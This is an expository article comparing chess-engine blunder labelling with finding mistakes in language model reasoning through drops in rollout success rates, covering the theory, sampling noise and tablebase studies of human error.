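# Locating mistakes in language model reasoning by drops in a value estimate, compared with chess engine analysis

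## What a value drop is and what counts as the mistake

Chess software marks a move as a blunder when its estimate of the position falls sharply from just before the move to just after it. Researchers apply the same idea to the long reasoning that large language models write out before answering hard problems. After each step, they estimate how likely the model still is to reach a correct final answer, and they treat the step where the estimate falls as the mistake. The method appeals mostly because nobody has to read the reasoning, but the step it picks out may not be the one where the reasoning went wrong.

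On present evidence, a sharp fall in the value estimate helps show where to restart a solution but doesn't reliably locate the error. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) had the model retry wrong solutions from just before the first sharp fall and from just after it. The earlier restart generally did better for the same number of attempts. In a worked example from the same study, however, the estimate fell sharply twice, and neither fall was at the arithmetic error. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to find the first wrong step of a solution, and those trained on estimates of this kind did worse on average than those trained on human marking. Predicting the step that makes a solution fail from a model's internal activations takes less compute, but in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State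 Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found that no single predictor they tested beat a rule based only on the length of the reasoning.

These studies do not all define "the mistake" the same way, which explains some of the apparent conflict between them.

### How chess software marks a blunder

A chess engine takes a position and returns a recommended move and a number, called the engine evaluation. To compute the evaluation, it searches the available moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth, counted in half-moves. It scores the positions at the ends of these lines and works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move. The evaluation is usually given in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and by convention a positive number favours White. It is an estimate, because the search almost never reaches the end of the game.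 The exact value of a position is the win, draw or loss that would result from perfect play by both sides, and for most positions nobody knows it.

Stockfish, a free engine that many chess sites rely on, supplies only evaluations and best moves. Its developers point out that websites add labels such as "blunder" afterwards. Lichess, a chess site that runs Stockfish on its players' games, converts the evaluations before and after each move into winning chances and compares them. It does this because a loss of 300 centipawns ruins an equal position but barely matters in one that is already won. A Lichess forum thread, *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, quotes the cut-offs from the site's source code: a fall of 0.3 is a blunder, 0.2 a mistake and 0.1 an inaccuracy. The formula quoted in another thread, *What is the difference between blunders, mistakes and inaccuracies in chess mean?*, runs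 from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a fall of 0.3 is 15 percentage points, not 30 as posters in the first thread assumed. For example, a move that lowers a player's chance of winning from 60% to 44% is a blunder.

The software's mark shows only that the player's prospects were better before the move. It doesn't give a reason, as a human annotator would by writing, for example, that the move leaves a knight undefended. The method is easy to apply in other fields because it needs only a sequence of positions and a way to score each one.

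### From positions to prefixes

For a language model, the counterpart of the chess game is the trace, the written reasoning that the model produces in one attempt at a problem. Researchers divide the trace into steps of different sizes. Ko and colleagues treat each token, a word or piece of a word, as a step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a collection of solutions in which experts marked the errors, uses paragraphs. Subhnil and colleagues merge neighbouring paragraphs until each step has at least 400 tokens, which is more than half a page of print. Papers that identify "the step where it went wrong" therefore differ greatly in how precisely they locate the mistake.

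A prefix is a trace cut off after a given step or token, and it plays the part of the position on the board. To put a number on it, researchers take a problem whose answer they know, hand a model the problem together with the prefix, and let the model write on to a final answer. One such continuation is a rollout. The model samples its words with some randomness, so repeating the exercise gives different continuations, and some end in the right answer while others do not. If $M$ of $N$ rollouts from the prefix ending at step $t$ are correct, the success rate is

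$$\hat{V}_t = \frac{M}{N},$$

which estimates the value $V_t$, the probability that a continuation from that point will end correctly. The value drop at step $t$ is $V_{t-1} - V_t$. Doing this for the bare problem and then for every prefix in turn gives a curve, one for each trace. Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, draw theirs from 128 rollouts per prefix. The number matters a good deal. When the true value is 0.5, the typical chance error (the standard error) of the success rate is about 0.04 with 128 rollouts and about 0.18 with eight.

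The value curve can rise as well as fall, and researchers have begun to name its shapes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) counts a prefix as "high" when the rollouts show with 95% confidence that success is more likely than failure. With 50 rollouts, this requires a success rate of at least 0.64. A trace that starts high, drops below that level and ends high again is a "dip & recover". In a trace that "reached high but ends low", the model was likely to reach the right answer at some point but no longer was by the end.

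The value depends on which model writes the continuations. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, call this model the completer. It may be the model that wrote the trace, as it is for Bachmann and colleagues, or a different one. A strong completer may notice and correct a slip that a weak one would build on, so the same prefix can have a value of 0.9 with one completer and 0.3 with another. *SCAN* (2025) argues against reading success rates as marks for correctness, because they measure what the completer can do from a step, and completers make mistakes of their own. An engine evaluation also depends on assumptions about who plays on, but it is based on the best play the engine can find for both sides, while a rollout is just what the completer happens to write.

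Success rates differ from chess engine evaluations in two other ways. An engine needs only the rules of the game, but estimating a success rate requires a known correct answer to check the rollouts against. The check also covers only the final answer, so a continuation that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning counts as a success.

Rollouts are slow and take a lot of compute, so researchers also train models to predict scores directly. A process reward model, or PRM, scores every step of a trace, while an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. The training labels for a PRM can come from people who read the steps or from rollouts. Wang and colleagues describe a "soft" rollout label, which is the success rate, and a "hard" one, which is 1 if any rollout reaches the correct answer and 0 if none does. Zhang and colleagues object that a PRM trained on rollout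 labels learns to predict whether the answer will eventually be correct, which is what a value model does, when it should judge whether the current step is correct.

### Three targets

The oldest and most natural meaning of "the mistake" is the first invalid step, which is the earliest step that a person or a checker judges to be false or not to follow from what comes before it. Zheng and colleagues asked their annotators to look for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts and missing conditions or justifications, and otherwise to rely on their own expertise. They stopped at the earliest error because it is hard to say whether the steps after it are correct. If a solution gets $x = 2$ where it should have $x = 3$, the algebra that follows may be flawless but use the wrong number.

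This step can be hard to find. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) warns that the first place where something looks wrong may come after the step that caused it. The first invalid step also does not have to be the cause of the wrong answer. In a physics example from the annotation rules in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), step 2 has a body released from height $2R$ when the problem gives $R$, and step 7 separately uses an incorrect displacement that determines the final number. Under these rules, step 2 is the error, and a trace can contain an error even when its final answer is correct.

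In a chess-style analysis, the mistake is the step where the success rate drops most from one prefix to the next. This definition makes no reference to truth or logic. The step it identifies depends on the model that completes the prefixes, and with few rollouts it can also change by chance. Some researchers therefore count a drop only if it exceeds a threshold. Ko and colleagues require the drop to exceed 0.1 by more than 1.645 standard errors of the difference.

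The unrecoverable step is the first step from which the success rate stays at or below a small threshold for the rest of the trace, so a temporary drop does not count. Subhnil and colleagues set the threshold at 0.1 instead of zero so that one lucky success in 16 rollouts does not make a prefix count as recoverable. Many wrong traces have no unrecoverable step. In some, the problem was too hard for the model from the start. In others, the model still has a fair chance of success at the last prefix but then gives a wrong answer.

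Papers do not always distinguish these targets. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), for instance, treats the first prefix with no successful rollout as the location of the first error. This criterion is close to the definition of an unrecoverable step, but the paper uses it to locate an invalid one.

### One trace, three answers

An invented example shows how far apart the targets can lie. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6. The correct answer is 33: there are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, and the 8 multiples of 12 appear in both lists. A rather weak model writes five steps, with these success rates:

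| Step | Content of the step | Success rate afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | the problem alone | 0.70 | |
| 1 | Count the multiples of 4 and of 6, then subtract those counted twice. | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 2 | A number divisible by both 4 and 6 is a multiple of 24. | 0.65 | −0.07 |
| 3 | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6. | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| 4 | There are 4 multiples of 24, so 4 numbers were counted twice. | 0.15 | −0.45 |
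| 5 | 25 + 16 − 4 = 37, so the answer is 37. | 0.00 | −0.15 |

The first invalid step is step 2, since 12 is divisible by both numbers but is not a multiple of 24. The value estimate drops little there because most continuations still count the overlap correctly. The largest drop comes at step 4, which uses the false claim, and the completer rarely corrects it afterward. Step 4 contains no new error, since there are 4 multiples of 24 up to 100 and the rest follows from step 2. About one in seven continuations after step 4 still reaches the correct answer, 33, so the unrecoverable step is step 5 with a threshold of 0.1 and step 4 with a threshold of 0.2.

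The three would still differ with more rollouts, and fewer would make them harder to tell apart. With 64 rollouts per prefix, the drop of 0.07 at step 2 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08, and nobody looking at the curve would pick it out. The threshold that Ko and colleagues use, applied here to whole steps, would be about 0.22 for step 4. The drop at step 4 easily exceeds it, and no other step would pass. With only eight rollouts, the rule that picks the first prefix without a success would usually pick step 5. About 27% of the time, all eight rollouts after step 4 would fail and the rule would pick step 4 instead. It would almost never pick step 2.

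### Why the location matters

The best step to locate depends on the purpose. One purpose is to repair an answer by discarding the bad part of the trace and letting the model continue from the rest. In the invented trace, cutting just before the largest fall keeps steps 1 to 3 and gives a success rate of 0.60. This is far better than continuing after step 4 but worse than starting over, which gives 0.70. Cutting before the first invalid step gives 0.72. So the largest fall need not mark the best place to cut, even for repair, where the value is what matters.

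Locating the error also matters for training. Wang and colleagues argue that a PRM's ability to locate errors makes it a valuable signal for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and for automatic correction. Locating errors inaccurately makes that signal worse. Under the hard label, steps 1 to 4 of the invented trace would normally all count as good, including the false claim in step 2. Penalizing the step with the largest fall in value would penalize step 4, which would discourage counting and a deduction that are both correct given the earlier steps.

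Another use for locating mistakes is auditing. Zheng and colleagues present error-finding as part of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems on work that people find hard to check. Length alone can make a trace impractical to check. Bachmann and colleagues note that reasoning models regularly produce 128,000 tokens on a difficult mathematics question, about as much text as a novel. A reader with limited time would benefit from being directed to the one paragraph worth checking. But a reader directed to step 4 will confirm that 24, 48, 72 and 96 are multiples of 24, and may well move on satisfied. An auditor often won't know the right answer either. Without it, the auditor can't compute success rates and has to rely on the predictions of a model trained on problems with known answers.

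## Theory: when a value drop and a mistake coincide

If a chess position is valued by its outcome under perfect play, its value to a player falls after that player's own move only when the move is an error. A language model's success rate from a prefix depends on what the model tends to do from there, not on what is possible, so some errors barely change it and some sound steps lower it. Elementary probability is enough to work out when each of these happens.

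### Exact values in chess

Score the exact value of a position, from one player's side, as 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. When it is that player's turn, the exact value equals that of the best position the player can reach:

$$v(s) = \max_a v(s_a),$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$. The move that the player chooses leads to one of these positions, so the value afterwards can equal the maximum but never exceed it. If it is lower, some other move would have kept the better result. Tablebases, which are databases of endings with few pieces, store exact values, so in those endings the comparison needs no estimate at all.

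The opponent's moves can only raise this value or leave it unchanged. Every drop in it is therefore an error by the player, and a player who loses from a drawn or won position must have made at least one. This standard is coarse, because no move in a lost position counts as an error, even if it allows mate in one when another move would have delayed mate for fifty moves.

### Why a model's value rises as well as falls

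For a language model, an average takes the place of the maximum. Suppose the model continues a prefix with step $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, and the value after that step is $V_a$. Then the value before the step is

$$V_{t-1} = \sum_a \pi(a)\,V_a.$$

The value before a step is already the average of the values that the step can lead to, so the expected change is zero. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves this in two lines for single tokens, and the same argument works for steps of any size. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) compares it to a fair game, in which a player's expected holdings after the next round equal their current holdings.

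If a step can raise the value, the alternatives to it must on average lower it. For example, a problem may depend on an insight that the model has one time in five. If the value is 0.90 with the insight and 0.30 without it, the value beforehand is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42. A trace that continues without the insight then shows a drop of 0.12, although every statement in it may be true. A step that raises the value from 0.50 to 0.60 also counts as progress, even if another step would have raised it to 0.95.

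In reinforcement learning, this change in value is called the advantage, and a value drop is the advantage with its sign reversed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the advantage as measuring whether an action was better or worse than the typical action of the policy, which here is the model. This comparison suits training, which aims to improve on the model's current behavior, but it is a poor standard for correctness because the model's typical step can be wrong.

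The expected change is zero only when the completer is the model that wrote the trace and works under the same conditions. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), on models that control robots, defines the success probability relative to the policy, the history and the remaining budget, so a value of zero means certain failure only for that policy with that budget. A different completer can make the curve drift. Suppose the trace reaches a fork where the right branch always leads to success and the wrong one always leads to failure. The writer takes the right branch half the time, and a stronger completer takes it nine times in ten. The completer's value is 0.90 before the fork and averages 0.50 after the writer's choice, so the curve falls by 0.40 on average because the writer is weaker than the completer.

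Making the completer ever stronger would not bring the method closer to exact analysis in chess, because a model can take back a sentence but a player can't take back a move. Rollouts reveal errors only because completers sometimes fail to correct them. Given enough room, a perfect completer would correct any false step and solve the problem, so its value would stay at 1 until the final answer, even after a mistake.

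### What every failed trace contains

Adding up the changes along a trace cancels all the intermediate values:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(V_t - V_{t-1}\right) = V_T - V_0 = R - V_0,$$

where $R$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *Li²SAO* (2026) derives this sum together with the zero expected change. In a failed trace the changes therefore add up to $-V_0$, minus the starting value. In the five-step trace of the previous section, which began at 0.70, they do add up to −0.70.

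Every failed trace that starts with a value above zero thus contains at least one drop, so a rule that treats the largest drop as the mistake will always flag a step. But the drops need not point to any particular step. For example, a model working through a multiple-choice question might note fourteen true considerations that each make a wrong option look slightly better. If each lowers the value by 0.05, the value falls from 0.70 to zero without a false statement or a conspicuous drop.

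The sum is correct even when the individual values are wrong, as long as the sequence ends at the actual result. *OPPO* (2026) calculates a value for every token with a formula instead of rollouts, and on 200 traces from the MATH-500 problem set, the sum differed from the expected total by only 0.007 on average. This checks only the last value in each sequence.

If a trace's value starts near zero and stays there, it can't drop much. Subhnil and colleagues tested two reasoning models on hard mathematics problems. In more than half of the wrong traces, the success rate was 0.1 or lower at every prefix they evaluated, including the bare problem. Those traces could not show a drop larger than 0.1, however many errors they contained.

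Studying only failed traces also builds in a downward trend. Suppose 100 traces have a value of 0.50, and at the next step half move to 0.70 and half to 0.30, so the average stays the same. Of the traces at 0.30, 35 will fail, compared with 15 of those at 0.70, so the average value after the step is 0.42 among the 50 failures. In general, if the current value is $V$ and the next value has mean $V$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the average drop among failures is $\sigma^2/(1-V)$. Bachmann and colleagues prove the counterpart for success, that the average value over correct traces never falls from one token to the next. They present the erratic curves of real traces as contradicting this result, since only 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model, rose more or less steadily. But the result concerns the average over correct traces, so single traces can fall sharply without contradicting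 it.

Large changes in the true value are rare. The final result is 0 or 1, so the variance of the result before the trace begins is $V_0(1-V_0)$, which is at most ¼. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *BRIAR* that the sum of the squared changes in value over a trace, averaged over all traces, equals this variance. A trace therefore contains, on average, at most one change of 0.5 or more, whether it has five steps or 10,000 tokens.

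### Errors without a drop

How far an error lowers the value depends on how often the model makes it. Let $p$ be the probability that the model chooses a particular token, $Q$ the value after that token and $W$ the average value after the alternatives. The value beforehand is $pQ + (1-p)W$, and subtracting $Q$ gives the drop:

$$V - Q = (1-p)(W - Q) \le 1-p.$$

Li (2026) proves a slightly sharper form of this bound in *The Variance of Thought*. A drop can be large only if the choice is unusual for the model and leads to much worse results than the alternatives.

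A value drop and a mistake coincide when an error meets both conditions. Ko and colleagues show a case in which a model has to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 3, 7 and 13. The model writes a second 7 where the 3 should be, and the success rate falls sharply at that token. The model would often have continued correctly from just before the token, but most continuations after it fail, and the trace ends with 22 instead of 25.

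A habitual error lowers the value less than a rare one. Suppose a model succeeds 5% of the time after falsely claiming that numbers divisible by both 4 and 6 are multiples of 24, and 95% of the time after making the correct claim. If it makes the false claim in only 5% of its attempts, the value beforehand is 0.905 and the error lowers it by 0.855. If it makes the false claim in 95% of its attempts, the value beforehand is 0.095 and the same error lowers it by only 0.045. In the second case the model was almost certain to make the error, so the earlier value already reflected the likely failure.

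For whole steps, $p$ has to be the total probability of all wordings of the same error, because any exact paragraph is improbable. If the model makes an error in some wording 95% of the time, the drop averaged over those wordings can't exceed 0.05.

Comparing the error with its alternatives, instead of with the model's average, would reveal the habitual error, because the gap between 0.95 and 0.05 is the same in both cases. But the alternative is hard to find. A continuation with a probability of 0.05 appears about once in twenty samples, and Li shows that the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the better choice. Someone reading the trace can see, without any sampling, that the claim is false.

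An error also lowers the value only slightly when the model usually corrects it. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 at a point where the value is 0.90, and then corrects the error 98% of the time, with each correction restoring the value to 0.90, the value just after the error is 0.882.

Other errors make no difference to the answer. A model that has to find the last digit of 7⁴ may write 2,411 instead of 2,401. The last digit is 1 either way, so the value does not change. An annotator would mark all these steps as invalid, but they barely change the value curve.

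### Drops without an error

The value can drop without a mistake when a model chooses a valid but harder method. Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 200. In 70% of its attempts it uses the formula for such sums and succeeds 95% of the time. In the rest it adds the numbers one by one and succeeds 40% of the time. Before the model chooses a method, the value is 0.785. When it starts adding one by one, the value drops by 0.385 to 0.40, although the method is correct. Exact values in chess don't drop for this reason, because a difficult win has the same value as an easy one.

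*SCAN* finds signs of this in real solutions. The study used four models as completers on the human-marked solutions of ProcessBench, ran eight rollouts from each step, and placed the error at the first step from which no rollout succeeded. When a completer placed the error too early, it was usually on a question that it seldom answered correctly. It probably could not finish the solution even from a correct prefix. Using few rollouts makes early placement more likely, since all eight rollouts fail about 17% of the time from a correct prefix with a value of 0.2.

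### Delayed drops

The value falls when recovery becomes unlikely, and this can happen well after the error. Suppose a model makes a rare sign error at a point where success was practically certain. It then passes three places where it might check its work. At each it notices the error half the time, and if it does, it goes on to succeed. The value after the error is the chance that at least one check catches it:

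| Point in the trace | Value afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Before the error | 1.00 | |
| The sign error | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| The model misses the error at the first check | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| The model misses it at the second check | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| The model misses it at the third check | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The largest drop comes at the last missed opportunity to catch the error, as far from the error as the trace allows. The passage at that point may contain no false statement, only the model continuing without rechecking its earlier steps.

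This example exaggerates a tendency that *SCAN* also reports. On questions that the completers usually answered correctly, the estimated location often missed the mistake by a little, less often by a lot, and was more often too late than too early. The completers compared in the study include a Llama model and a better one, a Qwen model trained for mathematics. The Qwen model's late locations were concentrated on questions it could usually solve, while the Llama model's were spread more evenly. *SCAN* attributes the difference to the Qwen model's greater ability to correct errors.

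Telling these explanations apart requires reading the text or running more rollouts, because the shape of the curve is not enough. In Ko and colleagues' worked example, the success rate falls sharply twice, from 0.69 to 0.34 and later from 0.44 to 0.16, but neither fall is at the arithmetic error. The rate then climbs to 0.80 once the model writes that its work may be wrong and begins to correct it. The falls could reflect a harder route, a delayed effect or partly chance.

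### Drops caused by sampling noise

A success rate from a few rollouts is very uncertain, so *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) argues for training on the count, such as four successes out of eight, instead of treating 0.5 as the true value.

A drop is the difference between two such estimates and carries the errors of both. With $N$ rollouts on each side, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_{t-1}(1-V_{t-1})}{N} + \frac{V_t(1-V_t)}{N}}.$$

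The table assumes that the true value is 0.5 throughout, so every apparent drop is due to chance. The last column assumes a trace of 20 steps, which has 20 adjacent pairs of prefixes if the bare problem counts as a prefix.

| Rollouts per prefix | Standard error of the drop | Chance of an apparent drop of 3/8 or more | Expected number in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.35 | 14.5% | 2.9 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 10.5% | 2.1 |
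| 16 | 0.18 | 2.5% | 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.088 | under 0.01% | under 0.01 |

With eight rollouts, a trace in which nothing changed will have about two drops of 3/8 or more. Drops of 1/2 or more occur in 3.8% of adjacent pairs, or about three times in every four such traces, so the drop of 0.45 at step 4 of the invented trace would not stand out.

Total noise also grows with the length of the trace, whereas the true squared changes add up to at most ¼ on average, however long the trace is. With eight rollouts per prefix and a value near 0.5, noise adds 0.0625 to the sum for each adjacent pair of prefixes, so it matches that maximum after four steps and reaches five times the maximum after 20. Evaluating more prefixes with the same small number of rollouts locates a true drop more precisely but also produces more false drops.

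When one estimate is low by chance, the curve falls and then tends to rise again at the next prefix, while a true drop persists in later estimates. Fresh rollouts from just before and just after a suspicious step are a better test than the rollouts that made it look suspicious.

Small numbers of rollouts are nonetheless common. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) used eight per step for their standard comparison and four for a reward from Setlur and colleagues, which is based on the change in value at each step and so depends on a difference that is harder to estimate. Subhnil and colleagues used 4 to 16 per prefix and suspect that the resulting noise hindered their attempts to predict the unrecoverable step. Some of their traces were classified as different types of failure depending on which of two sets of rollouts they used.

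Ko and colleagues used 64 rollouts and a threshold that allows for noise, but they tested every token. At a true value of 0.5, chance alone would exceed their threshold about three times in 1,000 tokens. Depending on the model, between 9% and 48% of the sharp falls they found were at tokens the model had chosen with a probability above 99%. By the bound on habitual errors, the true drop at such a token is less than 0.01, yet the measured drop had to be at least 0.18 to count. Ko and colleagues treat these tokens as failures to which the model is strongly inclined. But an almost certain failure lowers the value before the token, not at it, so the measured falls must come from noise or from some mismatch between the traces and the rollouts.

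These impossible drops allow a rough estimate of how many sharp falls are false overall. For Qwen3-8B, tokens chosen with near certainty make up 69% of all tokens and 48% of the sharp falls. If false drops are equally likely at every token, about seven in ten of its sharp falls are false. The same calculation gives about one in eight for Llama-3.2-1B. The other Qwen and Llama models lie in between, and every Qwen model has a higher share than any Llama model. Ko and colleagues' restarts, which used fresh rollouts, fit this pattern. On failed traces from MATH-500 problems, restarting just before the first sharp fall instead of just after it raised the success rate by 0.12 to 0.15 for the Qwen models and by 0.20 to 0.32 for the Llama models.

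## Chess moves judged against known results

In chess endings covered by tablebases, a drop in value locates an error with certainty.

A program builds a tablebase backwards, starting from finished positions such as checkmates. If the side to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, the program records a win. If every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent, it records a loss. It applies these two rules repeatedly until they settle no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. This requires no judgment about what makes a position good, but the tablebases for seven pieces took up more than 100 terabytes by 2016.

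*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a six-piece tablebase to check moves from real games. The study started with about 200 million games from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play each other, and about one million tournament games between the world's strongest players. From these it took every position with at most six pieces, counting kings and pawns, in which the player to move was not already in a lost position. This gave 24.6 million decisions from online play and 880,000 from top-level play.

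A move counted as a blunder if it worsened the position's exact value, by turning a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The study excluded lost positions because no move can make them worse. The definition needs no cutoff because exact values have only three levels, so any drop is at least half a point.

### What predicts a blunder

Because the labels were certain, Anderson and colleagues could study when players blunder without doubting which moves were blunders. They measured the difficulty of a position by its "blunder potential", the share of legal moves that are blunders. If 15 of 20 legal moves turn a win into a draw or a loss, the blunder potential is 0.75, and a player choosing at random would blunder 75% of the time.

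Real players do much better than that. A simple model fits their results fairly well: players are $c$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential $\beta$, the predicted blunder rate is

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta},$$

and the best fit was $c \approx 15$ for the online players and $c \approx 100$ for the top players. The fitted curves give these rates:

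| Blunder potential | Online players | Top players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Stronger players blundered less often, but skill mattered less than the position. Among online players rated from 1200 (weak amateurs) to 1800 (strong amateurs), the weakest blundered less often at a given blunder potential than the strongest did at a potential 0.2 higher. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

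In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The player to move was winning in all of these positions and could do no worse than draw, so nobody had a reason to give up the win on purpose. In the longer journal version of the study, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2017) checked whether the stronger players blundered because they moved too fast. The pattern remained when they kept only moves made with at least ten seconds left on the clock and after more than 0.735 seconds of thought.

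In games with three minutes for each player, the time left on the clock had little effect on the blunder rate until about ten seconds remained. At that point the rate ranged from about 5% to 7.5%, depending on the player's rating, and it rose to about 11% for everyone as the clock approached zero. Players blundered on 4% of the moves they made almost instantly and on more than 8% of those that took over three seconds. This is probably because players spend longer on harder decisions, and the extra time only partly makes up for the difficulty.

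To compare these influences directly, Anderson and colleagues trained a program to predict blunders on a sample in which half the moves were blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time:

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of the position's difficulty | 75% |
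| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Ratings and time added nothing once the program had the difficulty measures, but they did help when the position was held fixed. In 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, predictions from the player's rating alone were correct 62% of the time, and adding time raised this to 63%. An online quiz gave chess players a version of the task, showing them two positions and asking in which one White had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the program.

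In the study, the difficulty of a position affected how often players blundered but not which moves counted as blunders. A success rate estimated from rollouts depends both on whether the model has made a mistake and on how hard the rest of the problem is for it.

### Moves that keep the draw but lose chances

Exact values also don't measure how hard a move makes the game for the opponent, which players care about. Two moves can both keep a draw even if one sets the opponent difficult problems and the other makes the draw easy. Anderson and colleagues suggest that choosing the easy draw could count as a "softer" kind of blunder, because it gives up a real chance that the opponent will make a mistake.

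In an invented example, the opponent loses 30% of the time after the difficult move and 5% of the time after the easy one, and otherwise draws. The player's expected score is 0.65 after the difficult move and 0.525 after the easy one. The easy move therefore scores 0.125 points less on average, although both moves have an exact value of ½. Against a perfect opponent, the two moves would score the same.

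This softer standard is much closer to a language model's success rate, since both depend on what a fallible player or model is likely to do next. But it is less certain than a tablebase because it requires an estimate of how often opponents make mistakes, which differs between beginners and grandmasters.

The chance of a blunder may even differ between two games that reach the same position. The previous move almost never matters under the rules, but Anderson and colleagues found that blunder rates in common positions often varied with it. The rate differed between the opponent's two most common previous moves by at least 5 percentage points in more than 10% of these positions, and by at least 20 points in more than 1%. Some of the smaller differences must be due to chance, because a previous move could qualify with only 50 occurrences. At a blunder rate of 10%, a comparison between two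 groups of 50 has a standard error of 6 points. The larger differences are less likely to be due to chance. The earlier play may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or a poor previous move may indicate that one of the players has misunderstood the position.

### From centipawns to winning chances

Most moves in a chess game happen with more than six pieces on the board, where software has to rely on engine evaluations. Anderson and colleagues decided against using these as error labels, even though engines play far better than people. An engine's preferred move isn't guaranteed to be the best one. The engine may also rate one move above another when both lead to the same result, under perfect play and in practice, which makes it hard to call the lower-rated move an error. They also saw no clear rule for deciding from an evaluation whether a move was an error.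 Such labels would reflect the engine's design and search depth as well as the player's mistakes.

Lichess uses engine evaluations anyway, and converts them into winning chances with this formula:

$$\text{Win\%} = 50 + 50\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}}-1\right),$$

where $c$ is the evaluation in centipawns from the player's side. The result is 50% for a level position, and the curve flattens towards 0% and 100% as one side's advantage grows. Since some level games end in draws, Win% is really closer to an expected score than to a probability of winning.

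The constant in the formula comes from games between people. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), by the programmer who fitted the curve, explains that Lichess had previously used an equation set by hand. The programmer downloaded the site's games from June 2022, more than 87 million, and kept games of at least eight minutes in which both players were rated 2300 or higher. Removing abandoned games, losses on time and very short games left 75,000 data points.

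Win% therefore estimates the score that strong human players get from positions with a given evaluation. These players correspond to the completers used with language models. The formula's only input is the engine's evaluation, so a difficult position and an easy one get the same Win% if their evaluations match. Lichess acknowledges that Stockfish can show whether a move is sound but not how hard it is to find.

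A raw drop in centipawns can be misleading because, under the formula, the same drop changes Win% by different amounts depending on the starting evaluation. Losing 100 centipawns from a level position lowers Win% from 50.0 to 40.9, or about 9 points. Losing 100 from +600 lowers it from 90.1 to 86.3, or about 4 points. A loss of 300 centipawns lowers Win% by about 25 points from a level position, 15 from +600, and 6 from +900.

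Before Lichess labelled moves this way, a player complained in the forum thread *result-prediction based mistake system* that the site called a drop from +9 to +5 a blunder and a drop from +0.4 to −0.4 only an inaccuracy. The player thought the second move was worse, because the first merely made a won game take longer. The present formula still counts the first drop as the larger loss, at 10.2 points compared with 7.4, but the two are much closer than the raw losses of 400 and 80 centipawns.

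The conversion also roughly reproduces the rule that nobody can blunder in a lost position. On Lichess a blunder is a loss of at least 15 points of Win%, and a player whose Win% is already below 15, which corresponds to an evaluation of about −4.71 pawns, cannot lose that much. However, the site's code treats forced checkmates separately, as a poster in *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?* points out. Allowing a forced checkmate is a blunder if the evaluation was above −7 pawns beforehand, so a player who is six pawns down can still blunder this way, even if perfect play would have lost the game anyway.

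### Where a blunder begins

Win% has no natural steps like those between a win, a draw and a loss, so someone has to choose how large a drop counts as a blunder. Lichess sets the cutoffs at 5 points of Win% for an inaccuracy, 10 for a mistake and 15 for a blunder.

The site's code gives them on the scale from −1 to +1, which is easy to misread. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, tested how well language models comment on chess moves and needed labels for good and bad moves. They used the Lichess formula with cutoffs of 10, 20 and 30 points, which they describe as the ones that Lichess applies. Those cutoffs are twice as lenient as the site's own, and they change the labels of several of the moves discussed above:

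| Evaluation before and after | Points of Win% lost | Label with cutoffs of 5, 10 and 15 | Label with cutoffs of 10, 20 and 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to −100 | 9.1 | inaccuracy | none |
| 0 to −300 | 25.1 | blunder | mistake |
| +600 to +500 | 3.8 | none | none |
| +600 to +300 | 15.0 | mistake | inaccuracy |

The move in the last row counts as a mistake on Lichess, just short of a blunder, because the unrounded loss is 14.995 points. If the evaluation had fallen one centipawn further, to +299, a difference no player could detect, the move would have been a blunder.

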